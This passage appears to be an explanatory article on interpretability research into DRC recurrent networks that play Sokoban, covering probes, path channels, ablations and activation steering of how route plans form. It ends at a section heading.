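# Forward and backward plan building in recurrent networks that play Sokoban

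## Sokoban, the DRC network and the question about its plans

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a marked target square. Artificial intelligence researchers use it to study planning, because a careless push can make a level unsolvable long before this becomes apparent. In 2019 a team at DeepMind introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a recurrent neural network (one that carries a memory from each moment to the next), and trained it to play Sokoban by trial and error alone. Later studies of the internals of such networks found that the memory stores the routes along which boxes will travel, and that these routes grow piece by piece, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the pieces meet. It is still an open question what kind of process this is.

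### The game

In the version these studies use, a board holds four boxes and four targets, and any box may fill any target. At each step the agent, the piece that the network controls, moves one square up, down, left or right. The agent can't pull boxes, but if one is on the square ahead, the agent pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks the pushed box, nothing moves.

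The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so some pushes cannot be undone. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it. Suppose one free square separates a box from the top wall, and a target lies two squares to the box's right. Two pushes to the right put the box on the target. But if the agent pushes the box up once, the box touches the wall and the agent can no longer get above it, so the box can only move left and right along that row. If the row has no target, the level is lost, although the agent can still walk around and push the other three boxes. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, a box in a corner that is not a target, which can never move again. Boxes can also trap each other. Two boxes side by side against a wall are both stuck permanently, because each occupies the square where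 the agent would have to stand to push the other along the wall.

Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Papers often cite this result, and *SokoBench* (2026), a test of planning in language models, uses it to explain its choice of game. But the theorem is about boards of any size and implies little about small ones. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that A*, a standard search program, found optimal solutions to the boards used here in a few seconds to 15 minutes per level.

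During training, the agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, gains 10 for finishing the level, and loses a small amount at every step. The DeepMind team and the later Cambridge study set this step penalty at 0.01, while the research organisation FAR.AI set it at 0.1. Over 30 moves, the median solution length on the easiest training levels, the smaller penalty adds up to 0.3 points and the larger one to 3, compared with at most 14 points for the boxes and the finish. All three teams also discounted future reward by 3% per step, so a finishing bonus 30 steps away counts for about 4 points instead of 10. Every version therefore favours shorter solutions, and FAR.AI's does so more strongly.

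The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, generated and released along with the DRC itself. It has three grades:

- The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels, straight from a random level generator.
- The medium set has 450,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Guez and colleagues generated fresh levels and kept those that a small DRC, with its memory wiped at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. That small network solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels.
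- The hard set has 3,332 levels, all of which defeated a larger DRC ten times over. The larger network had trained on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels up to a success rate of about 85%.

So "hard" here means hard for a DRC, which need not be the same as hard for a search program.

### Learning without a simulator

Reinforcement learning adjusts a program according to the reward its actions bring. Some of these programs are model-based, meaning they have a model of their environment that lets them compute what would follow from a move before making it. They usually also have a search routine that uses the model to compare possible futures. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, has the rules built in and uses a hand-written tree search. Its successor MuZero learns the model from experience but keeps the hand-written search. A model-free system has neither a model nor a search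 routine, and simply takes in the board, updates its memory and outputs a move.

The DRC is model-free. At each step it outputs a probability for every move and an estimate $v_t$ of the reward still to come. Training then compares that estimate with the reward $g_t$ that the following stretch of play brought in, and shifts the weights in the direction

$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t),$$

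where $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the move it made. A move that turned out better than the estimate becomes more likely in similar situations, and a move that turned out worse becomes less likely. The formula contains no routes, no future positions and no notion of a plan. If a trained network does hold a plan, that is because holding one helped to win points.

Guez and colleagues tested whether a network trained in this way could still behave like a planner. They looked for three signs of planning in its behavior: good results on unseen levels, learning from little data, and better play when the network gets extra time to compute before its first move. The DRC showed all three. After a billion training steps it solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels. Two networks with built-in planning machinery did worse under the same training. One that simulates possible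 futures solved 84%, and one that imitates value iteration, a classical planning method, solved 56%. A large ResNet, a deep network with no memory between steps, reached 96%, so a high score by itself is weak evidence of planning. All of this evidence comes from the network's behavior, which leaves open what the network computes internally.

### Inside a DRC

A DRC(D,N) network has D recurrent layers and runs through all of them N times before each move. One pass through the layers is a tick, and one move in the game is a step. The two networks that the later studies mainly examine are both DRC(3,3), so they have three layers and run three ticks per step.

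1. An encoder of a few convolutional layers turns the board into a stack of 32 grids, called channels. Each grid has one number for each square of the board.
2. The first recurrent layer reads this encoding and updates its memory. The second layer reads the encoding together with the first layer's new output, and the third does the same with the second layer's output. That is one tick.
3. The third layer's output goes back to the first layer, and the pass repeats with the same weights until the network has run three ticks.
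4. A fully connected layer reads the third layer's final output and produces the move probabilities and the value estimate.

The recurrent layers are ConvLSTMs. An LSTM is a standard memory unit that uses learned gates to decide what to keep, what to add and what to pass on. The convolutional version stores its memory as a stack of grids instead of one long list, so the number at row 3, column 5 of a channel belongs to the square at row 3, column 5 of the board, give or take a small shift that some channels acquire in training. Each layer has two such memories, a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$. In FAR.AI's version, a layer updates them at each tick by

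$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}}).$$

The labels "old" and "new" mark the values before and after the tick, and the symbol $\odot$ multiplies two stacks of grids number by number. Here $f$ controls how much of the old cell state survives, $i$ and $j$ together make up what comes in, and $o$ controls how much of the result shows in the hidden state. The layer computes all four in the same manner. For $o$ the formula is

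$$o = \tanh\left(U * e + V * h_{\text{below}} + W * h_{\text{old}} + b\right),$$

with $e$ for the encoded board, $h_{\text{below}}$ for the output of the layer below and $h_{\text{old}}$ for the layer's own hidden state one tick earlier. $U$, $V$ and $W$ are learned filters, and $b$ is a learned constant. (For the first layer, the third layer's output from the previous tick takes the place of the layer below.) The star stands for convolution: a filter of 3x3 weights computes the new value at a square from the old values at that square and its eight neighbors, and the same filter applies everywhere on the board. Anything the network learns about a box next to a wall in one part of the grid therefore carries over to the rest.

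With 3x3 filters, a signal moves at most one square each time a layer runs, or nine squares per step with three layers and three ticks. The DRC also has a faster way to send information across the board, which Guez and colleagues call pool-and-inject. After each tick, every layer takes the average and maximum of each of its channels over the whole board, passes these numbers through a learned linear map, and feeds the result to every square at the next tick. This can indicate that a feature is present somewhere on the board but not directly where, so the network still has to build a route from a box to a distant target mostly through signals between neighboring squares. When Guez and colleagues removed pool-and-inject, the network learned more slowly at first but ended up just as good.

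The map-like memory matters much more. Replacing the ConvLSTMs with ordinary LSTMs, which flatten the board into a list, reduced the share of test levels solved from 99% to 74%.

### The two networks

Most of the evidence about how these plans form comes from two trained networks. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained one at the University of Cambridge for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). FAR.AI researchers trained the other for their 2024 study and published its weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later analyzed that network weight by weight in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025).

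| | Cambridge network | FAR.AI network |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | DRC(3,3), 32 channels per layer | DRC(3,3), 32 channels per layer |
| Board as the network receives it | 8x8 squares, each with one of seven symbols | 10x10 color image, one pixel per square |
| Training levels | 900,000 unfiltered | 900,000 unfiltered |
| Training length | 250 million steps | 2.003 billion steps |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
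| Unseen unfiltered levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The two board sizes in the table have the same 8x8 playable area, because the Cambridge team removed only the outer ring, which is always wall in a Boxoban level. Training length is a bigger difference, since the FAR.AI network trained for eight times as long. It still solved only 76.6% of medium levels, which leaves plenty of failures to study. It has 1,285,125 weights, which is tiny by current standards. About 0.8 million of them are in the fully connected part that turns the finished memory into a move, so the recurrent layers, where the routes form, have less than half a million.

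The two groups are not fully independent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author on the Cambridge paper and both FAR.AI papers, and the 2024 FAR.AI study adapted the Cambridge method of reading plans. Agreement between the groups is still some evidence, since their networks, training code and board formats differ, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent groups.

### Search and constraint propagation

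Two families of methods could produce routes that grow from both ends. An example task is finding a path from a start square S to a goal square G on a grid with some walls.

- *Forward search* starts at S and repeatedly steps outward to squares one move further on, noting for each new square the one it came from. When it reaches G, the notes give the path.
- *Backward search* starts at G and collects the squares from which one move leads there, then the squares from which one move leads to those. When it reaches S, the path is complete.
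- *Bidirectional search* runs a forward search from S and a backward search from G at the same time. It stops when some square turns up in both, and joins the two half-paths there.
- *Local constraint propagation* gives every square a label, here an arrow or a blank, and rules that tie the label to those of its neighbors, such as "an arrow must point to G or to another arrow". All squares revise their labels again and again until every rule holds, and the path is whatever chain of arrows remains.

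In Sokoban, the agent must move boxes onto targets, and a box moves only if the agent can stand behind it and push. Each step of planning backward from a target is therefore an imaginary pull of a box away from that target.

A search records which squares connect to S or to G and can detect when it has finished, whereas constraint propagation updates each square using only its neighbors. A closed ring of arrows that leads nowhere would satisfy the arrow rule above, but a search from S would never return it as a path.

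A DRC's architecture does not determine whether it performs search or constraint propagation. Its small filters apply the same rule at every square on every tick, which seems well suited to constraint propagation, but they can also carry out a search as a wave that spreads from square to neighboring square.

The researchers have described the process in different ways. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to bidirectional search, with many routes growing in parallel. The 2024 FAR.AI study concluded, with low confidence, that its network does not search in the sense of generating several plans and selecting the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 paper called the process a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm". In all three accounts, the network stores routes and acts on them. It remains unclear how a piece of route that began at a box joins one that began at a target.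 The network may search for a link between them, weighing candidate routes by whether they reach the goal, or the squares in between may only come to agree with their neighbors.

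## Reading the plan and editing it

Studying how routes grow in a DRC requires a way to read them from the network, where nothing looks like a route at first sight. Between two moves, the memory of the Cambridge network consists of 12,288 numbers (three layers, two memories per layer, 32 channels per memory, 64 squares per channel). The Cambridge team trained simple classifiers to find the routes in these numbers. FAR.AI's researchers began the same way and later found single channels from which a person can read a route directly. Both groups then changed the stored routes and checked whether the agent's moves changed to match.

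### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues started from a guess about the form a plan would take. What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares around it, and a ConvLSTM keeps its memory in the layout of the board, so a plan might well consist of facts about single squares. They defined two such facts:

- *Box push direction* is, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if no box will leave the square again in this level.
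- *Agent approach direction* is, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never" if the agent will not step there again.

Suppose the agent is about to push a box along a row from column 3 to column 5 and leave it there. The box push direction is then "right" at columns 3 and 4, and "never" at column 5 because the box stays there. Once the agent has made the first push, the label at column 3 also becomes "never", unless a box will cross that square again later. The labels show the box's route to its final square when they are drawn as arrows on the board.

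These labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers can label a position only after the agent has played the level to the end. A classifier that gets the labels right from the network's current memory is therefore predicting the agent's future behavior.

The agent label records the direction in which the agent arrives at a square, while the box label records the direction in which a box leaves it. They are defined this way because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square, so the two labels describe the same event. Bush and colleagues also tried the reverse pair, the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction in which a box arrives. Their smallest classifiers were moderately worse at predicting the reversed agent label and slightly worse at predicting the reversed box label. They also tried simpler labels that record only whether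 the agent or a box will use the square again, without the direction. These were only a little easier to predict than the full labels, which suggests that the network stores directions and not just a set of squares to visit.

### How well the probes read the labels

The classifiers are linear probes. A probe takes the 32 cell-state values $g$ at one square, after the last tick of a step, and computes a score for each of the five possible labels $k$ (up, down, left, right and never):

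$$l_k = w_k \cdot g.$$

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Each $w_k$ has 32 learned weights, so this 1x1 probe has 160 in total, and it uses the same ones at every square. A 3x3 probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. The small size matters because a large classifier could learn to work out Sokoban moves by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

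The team trained the probes on 106,600 positions, collected by letting the finished network play 3,000 levels from the unfiltered training set. They tested the probes on 25,700 positions from 1,000 levels of the separate validation set. Each layer had its own probes, and the team trained each probe five times from different random starting weights. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on a seven-way code for what stands on each square of the board, instead of on the network's memory.

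Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here. On most boards the agent never pushes a box off most of the squares, so a probe that always answers "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score, which they computed separately for each label. For the label "up", precision $P$ is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the true "up" squares that the probe finds. The score combines them as

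$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is high only if both are high. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that never answers "up" scores 0 on that label. For the second layer, where the box probes did best, the scores were as follows.

| Label | Box push, 1x1 probe | Box push, 1x1, board only | Box push, 3x3 probe | Box push, 3x3, board only | Agent approach, 1x1 probe | Agent approach, 1x1, board only |
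|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.913 | 0.000 | 0.931 | 0.398 | 0.819 | 0.000 |
| Down | 0.926 | 0.000 | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.828 | 0.000 |
| Left | 0.925 | 0.000 | 0.935 | 0.407 | 0.828 | 0.000 |
| Right | 0.916 | 0.308 | 0.938 | 0.419 | 0.823 | 0.226 |
| Never | 0.994 | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.905 |

The "never" score is not very informative, because a board-only probe (bottom row) gets 0.963 on it while finding almost no pushes. That probe outputs only "never" and "right". Presumably it learned that a box on a square is likely to move but could not predict the direction, so it defaulted to one. About 27% of its "right" answers were correct, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four directions.

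In the second layer, the 3x3 box probe scores only about 0.02 higher than the 1x1 probe, while the board-only baseline rises from near zero to about 0.4. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network stores the label for a square at that square instead of spreading it over the neighborhood. Probes of 5x5 and 7x7 squares added little more. The conclusion fits the other two layers less well. When the probe also covers the neighboring squares, the score for "up" pushes rises from 0.80 to 0.92 in the first layer, and the score for "left" pushes rises from 0.81 to 0.92 in the third. One possible reason is that some channels are slightly shifted, so a 1x1 probe reads slightly the wrong place. FAR.AI measured shifts of up to two squares in its own network.

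Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows, which mostly formed connected paths from particular boxes to particular targets, often for the whole level within the first few steps. The agent's routes contained more errors than the boxes' routes, mostly on stretches where the agent walks without pushing anything. Bush and colleagues took this to mean that the network mainly plans in terms of boxes and fills in the agent's movements around them. In a 2024 FAR.AI study, Taufeeque and colleagues also predicted box directions more accurately than agent directions, with F1 scores of 86.4% and 72.3%. They trained similar probes on hard levels, with the memories of all three layers as input, and left out the first five steps of each level because the plan is still forming then.

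Bush and colleagues also used linear probes to test whether the network plans by keeping a list of coming moves, such as left, left, up, right. Such a network would need to store features like "my action in three steps". For each $n$ from 1 to 10, they trained a probe on the entire cell state of a layer to predict the action $n$ steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1x1 probe, but they beat probes trained only on the board by just a small margin, and the team rejected the idea. A map of routes would explain the small margin, because it makes some moves likelier than others, but when it holds routes for four boxes it is usually unclear which one the agent will follow first. The test covers only features that a linear probe can read, so it would have missed a list of moves stored in a nonlinear code.

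### Path channels

A probe combines all the channels of a layer into one prediction. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead inspected the channels of the FAR.AI network one at a time in *Interpreting learned search*, the weight-by-weight study also titled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They sorted all 96 hidden-state channels across the three layers into seven groups.

| Group | Number of channels | What the channels mark |
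|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Routes in two or more directions at once |
| Grid next action | 4 | The coming move, at the agent's own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The coming move, at every square of the board |
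| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, in some cases also boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the first three groups path channels. There are 59 path channels and 37 others. One can read a route from a box-movement channel just by looking at which squares are strongly active, although some channels mark a route with large negative values instead of positive ones.

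Labels assigned by eye may be wrong, so the team checked them with a regression that predicted each channel's activations from five facts about the current board, such as the positions of the agent and the empty targets, and twelve facts about future moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 using the board facts alone. The correlations were 0.51 and 0.13 for agent-movement channels, and 0.40 and 0.16 for the 21 unlabeled channels. The unlabeled channels therefore probably carry some information about future moves as well, though nobody has worked out what they do.

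Individual channels also predict moves far ahead. Their accuracy is measured by AUC, the probability that a channel is more active at a random square where its move will happen than at a random square where it won't, so 50% is chance. Together, the movement channels keep an AUC above 95% for moves up to 50 steps away. Short-term channels are accurate for roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels for moves 10 to 50 steps away. For downward box pushes, for example, the network has three channels of each kind.

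The long-term channels solve a problem that the Cambridge labels leave out. Box push direction allows one answer per square, the next push. But two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the agent will soon push one box right off a square, and much later push another box down off the same square. The network handles this in steps:

1. Well before either push, a long-term "down" channel is active at the square. The short-term "right" channel is active there too.
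2. The short-term "right" channel strongly suppresses the short-term "down" channel at that square. It does so through the gate $j$. The long-term channel keeps sending its signal toward the short-term "down" channel, but the signal has no effect yet.
3. The agent pushes the first box to the right. The next image of the board shows the agent and the box in new places, and filters from the encoder respond to them with the opposite sign to the route, which erases the finished move.
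4. With the short-term "right" channel now quiet, the suppression ends, the gate opens, and "down" appears in the short-term channel as the next push for this square.

### Wiping the memory

If the path channels are the network's memory of its plan, wiping them should hurt its play much more than wiping other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 2025 with an ablation, an experiment that disables part of a network to measure how much it matters. Before each step, they replaced the contents of chosen channels with what the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting from a blank memory. This erased any older information from those channels but kept what one step of computation can provide.

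On medium levels, wiping all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6% compared with the intact network, while wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the rate by 41.3%. Since the 10.5% loss is not zero, some of the 21 unlabelled channels may well hold something that matters over several steps. The researchers suspect that these channels hold rules of thumb used on harder levels.

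The network depends more on the hidden state than on the cell state. Replacing the cell state with its average value at the start of every step reduced performance by 21.3%, and doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The FAR.AI analysis therefore reads the hidden state, while the Cambridge probes read the cell state. The choice probably makes little difference to what one sees, because Taufeeque and colleagues found that the two look very similar.

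### From box routes to the next move

In the FAR.AI network, the researchers traced the chain of filters that turns box routes into the agent's move.

To push a box down, the agent has to start from the square above it, so a "down" mark for a box in row 4 requires a "down" mark for the agent in row 3. One filter in the second layer produces this mark by copying the pattern of a box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. Where a box could go down along several parallel paths, other weights in the same filter help to select one. The agent-movement channels have separate filters that fill in the walking between pushes, extending a path square by square until it reaches a box or the agent's position. The box-movement channels thus compute the path from box to target, and the agent-movement channels copy it and add the path from agent to box.

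To choose the next move, the network needs only the part of this path at the agent's square. Four grid next action channels, one per direction, extract it. They receive the routes from the agent-movement channels, and another channel, which detects the agent at the first tick, adds activation at the agent's square. The agent-movement channels for each direction also inhibit the grid next action channels for the other three. By the second tick, the channel for the next move stands out at the agent's square. Max-pooling then spreads this signal to every square of the pooled next action channels, and the final fully connected layer reads the move from them.

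The chain fits the Cambridge finding that the network does not store a list of timed actions. After each move, the mark on the agent's new square is enough to choose the next move.

### Steering the agent with probe vectors

Apart from the ablations, the results so far are about what probes can predict. A probe can pick up information that a network contains but doesn't use. To test whether the network uses the labels, one has to change them in its activations and see how the agent behaves.

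The list of weights $w_k$ in a 1x1 probe has as many entries as there are channels, so it can also serve as a direction in which to push the memory. Bush and colleagues added it to the cell state at a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + \alpha\, w_k.$$

The main experiments used a strength of $\alpha = 1$. The edit raises the probe's score for label $k$ by $\alpha\lVert w_k\rVert^2$. By construction, the probe will therefore tend to predict the new label there, so only what the agent does afterwards is informative.

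The team built two kinds of level in which there is a short way and a long way to succeed, and in which the unedited agent takes the short one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, all boxes and targets lie in one region, and the agent can walk to it by either path. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either of two routes. They drew 25 levels of each kind and made eight versions of each by rotation and reflection, which gave 200 per kind. The edit has two parts:

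- At every step, it adds the vector for "never" to the squares along the short way. In Agent-Shortcut levels this is the vector for agent approach direction, and in Box-Shortcut levels the one for box push direction.
- It adds the vector for the desired direction at a single square, either the first square of the long path or the starting square of the box, until the agent has stepped there or pushed the box away.

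An edit counts as a success only if the agent then solves the whole level by the long route. The control edits used vectors from probes with random weights, scaled to about the same length. The table gives the mean success rate over five probes, with one standard deviation.

| Level type and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 98.8% ± 0.0 |
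| Agent-Shortcut, random probes | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probes | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 80.6% ± 2.4 |
| Box-Shortcut, random probes | 31.5% ± 13.9 | 30.9% ± 25.8 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors work far better on average, but random vectors can sometimes send the agent the long way round too. For Agent-Shortcut levels in the third layer, the random probes had a mean success rate of 27.8% with a spread of 37.9 over five probes, which is possible only if at least one of them succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. A plausible reason random vectors can work is that any strong disturbance along the short path can spoil it, leaving only the long path intact.

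A follow-up experiment supports this reading. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and kept only the directional ones, success fell in both kinds of level, but much more in Agent-Shortcut levels. They suggested that the network chooses walking paths largely by avoiding certain squares and relies less on avoidance for box routes. The clearest evidence for a stored plan is therefore the Box-Shortcut result in the third layer, 80.6% against 4.1%, even though success rates are higher in Agent-Shortcut levels.

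The effect of the edit also depends on its strength, $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ changes little, while a large one pushes the activations outside the network's normal range, and success falls again. Editing two or three squares of the long way instead of one helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones. In the team's plotted examples at the standard strength, the decoded route switched to the long way after a few steps. The directional edit touched only one square of that route, so the network evidently filled in the rest. The same kind of edit can also help the agent solve levels that it otherwise loses unless given extra time to compute.

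### Editing on hard levels

The Shortcut levels are simple, and each offers two good ways to finish. Taufeeque and colleagues objected in 2024 that such toy levels mostly don't need long-term planning. They wanted an edit that would work at any step of an ordinary hard level, and they found that simply adding the vector was too blunt for that. Their edit makes the smallest change to the memory $h$ that lifts the probe's score for the wanted direction to a chosen level $\alpha$. With $p$ for the probe's weights, it is

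$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\, p.$$

If the score is already high enough, nothing changes. They also set the scores of the other directions and of "never" to zero.

On positions from hard levels, the box probe's edit changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the new direction would have pushed a box against a wall that it later needed to leave, and the agent tended not to follow it. An edit at one square evidently competes with other parts of the network that steer the agent away from such traps. To allow for this, the team also calculated a best-case score by trying all three alternative directions for a box and recording a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap. This score was 82.5%. The agent-direction probe did far worse, with 7.1% on average and 20.7% in the best case. When the researchers stopped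 editing, the network usually formed a better plan again and followed it.

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the exercise with the path channels. In 10,000 positions, they changed the activations of a group of channels according to their labels, to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to make.

| What the researchers edited | Agent took another intended move |
|---|---|
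| Pooled next action channels | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Grid next action channels | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Box probe (2024, best case) | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent probe (2024, best case) | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

The near-perfect scores at the top confirm that every move passes through those eight channels. They are not evidence of planning, because the channels sit right before the output, so editing them changes the decision after the network has made it. The box-movement score is the one relevant to planning, because the box-movement channels hold routes that extend far beyond the next move. The agent-movement score is low partly because the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is walking freely. When the agent is pushing a box, the box route determines the move, and the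 researchers did not exclude those positions.

### Prediction and use

The two groups disagree about what the probes have found. Bush and colleagues concluded that the representations their probes pick out cause the agent's behavior. The 2025 FAR.AI paper argues that such probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because a probe is trained only to predict and will put weight on any channel that correlates with the future route. Some of those channels may be by-products that later parts of the network don't use. When a researcher adds the probe's vector to the memory, part of the change is to channels that make no difference, and some of it may cause side effects.

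FAR.AI's own 2024 study offers a definition that makes the dispute easier to judge. Let $z_t$ be the network's memory now and $s_k$ a game position at some later step $k$. A plan is causally represented if a simple model $m$, such as a linear probe, meets two conditions. It has to predict the later actions,

$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k),$$

and the prediction has to remain true after somebody alters $z_t$. The second condition is the demanding one. Taufeeque and colleagues had also trained a probe to predict which box the agent would move next. Its F1 score was 74.2%, slightly better than that of the agent-direction probe, but edits with it worked in only 5.5% of cases on average and 15.1% at best. Good prediction alone is thus a poor guide to what the network uses.

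The FAR.AI objection seems too strong for box routes. The best-case probe edit scores only about four points below the channel edit, and the margins of error overlap. The probe score also comes from the earlier study, which used hard levels, so the gap could partly reflect a difference in positions. The researchers themselves note that the earlier probes drew their information from the path channels. So the box probe seems to find the right information along with some that is irrelevant.

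However, channel edits moved the agent more than twice as often as probe edits did (53.2% against 20.7%). The probe figure is far below the 90% to 99% success in Agent-Shortcut levels, probably mostly because the tests differ. In a Shortcut level, the agent can walk freely along either of two open paths, and "never" vectors are placed all along one of them. In a random position from a hard level, the agent is often pushing a box or lining up behind one, so an arrow for the agent has to compete with the box route. The random vectors in the Cambridge experiment also suggest that the Shortcut test is lenient, since a meaningless vector can sometimes pass it.

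The Cambridge pictures of growing routes show the arrows that probes decode at each tick. An arrow that appears briefly and then vanishes could be a step in the computation or could only accompany it, which limits what the pictures can prove. The FAR.AI account doesn't depend on decoding in the same way, because it starts from the weights of the filters that write into the path channels.

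## How route segments grow from boxes and from targets

Bush and colleagues probed the Cambridge network at the start of levels, after every step in some and after every tick in others, and drew the decoded arrows each time. In these sequences, a route starts as a short segment at a box or a target, and new arrows extend its free end until it links the two.

Segments that start at a box grow forward, in the direction the box will travel. In one level, a segment grows from the bottom-right box until it meets another that has grown back from the top-right target. Segments that start at a target grow backward. Their arrows still point toward the target, but each new arrow appears on the square that comes before the existing segment on the route. In one level, a route grows this way from the lower-right target to the lower-right box between the first and fifth ticks. Several segments can grow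 at once; in another level, two routes grow backward from the two topmost targets during the same tick.

Bush and colleagues published five examples each of forward, backward and parallel growth in addition to those in their main figure, taken from the memories of all three layers. They picked the examples by hand, and they also built the levels by hand so that the routes would be easy to see. They call the evidence qualitative. The examples show that these patterns occur, but not how common they are in ordinary Boxoban levels, where four routes often cross in a small space.

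The pictures could also look like growth even if nothing passed from square to square. If the activation along a whole route rose at the same time, but faster near the box, the probe's output would switch from "never" to an arrow at one square after another, starting at the box. Settling this requires examining the network's weights, and Taufeeque and colleagues found filters in the FAR.AI network that carry a route from each square to the next. Their analysis explains the Cambridge pictures only if the two networks learned the same method. That seems likely, since the researchers found the same kinds of filter in four more networks that they trained from different random starting weights.

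A convolution treats all squares alike, so a network that has learned a filter for lengthening one route will lengthen all of its routes at the same time, whether or not this helps. There is therefore less need for the explanation that Bush and colleagues suggest, which is that the network learned this parallel growth for efficiency. They contrast it with standard planning algorithms, which extend one position at a time.

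### Where a route starts

The network gets its first marks from the image of the board. In the FAR.AI network, the encoder consists of two convolutional layers with 4x4 filters and no nonlinearity, so each output is a weighted sum of pixel values. The learned filter $U$ from the encoder into a recurrent layer is also linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues could merge all three into a single filter that goes straight from the image to a gate of one path channel. Filters of widths 4, 4 and 3 combine into one of width $4+4+3-2=9$, which reaches about four squares in every direction. The agent is green in the image, boxes are brown and targets are red, so the colors of a merged filter's weights show what it responds to.

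The merged filters for the first layer's box-movement channels mark squares in the channel's direction from a box or the agent, and in the opposite direction from a target. The filters for a "right" channel mark squares to the right of a box, where a rightward route could begin, and squares to the left of a target, where one could end. The filters are not all alike, and one of those for "right" marks only the squares occupied by the box and the agent.

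The encoder has a reach of four squares, so it can mark more than one square at each end of a route. In the 8x8 playing area, a box and a target in the same row are at most seven squares apart, so the encoder may well mark most of a straight, open route before any growth begins. Growth from square to square matters more when the route has to turn or go around walls.

A box's route can also form without the agent as a starting point. Bush and colleagues removed the agent from five levels, which never happens in training, and the plans decoded from the Cambridge network still grew and linked boxes to targets. In some of these levels, the plan vanished after many steps, and they could not explain why.

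### One square at a time

The filters that lengthen a route are among the recurrent weights, $V$ and $W$ in the formula for the gates. Taufeeque and colleagues call these filters plan extension kernels ("kernel" is another word for a convolution filter). The simplest kind lengthens a straight line.

Suppose the "right" channel is active at a square, so a box there will move one square to the right. If the box keeps going, the channel should also be active at the next square to the right. The forward kernel, a 3x3 filter with one large weight on the left-hand neighbor, can do this by making each square copy the activation of the square to its left. The backward kernel has its large weight on the right-hand neighbor, so each square copies the activation of the square to its right, and the route gets longer at its starting end. The network has separate forward and backward kernels for all four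 directions, and the agent-movement channels have kernels of the same two kinds.

The growth pattern described above is an average over many filters. The FAR.AI network has three "down" channels for boxes in its first layer and three in its second. Each first-layer channel feeds into each second-layer channel through the four quantities $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$, so this one link has 36 separate filters. Taufeeque and colleagues plotted these filters individually after correcting for the small shifts of the channels. Many show the expected pattern, but most do not. Averaged together, they have high weights in the direction of growth and weights near zero elsewhere. The average is informative because a layer adds up the outputs of all its filters, but it represents the real sum well only if the input channels are about equally active.

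Layers run nine times per step in total, and a kernel can extend a route by one square each time. Routes actually grow far more slowly than this limit of nine squares per step. On a 20x20 test level, activations spread only 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target in the first four steps, compared with a limit of 36.

### A worked example in one row

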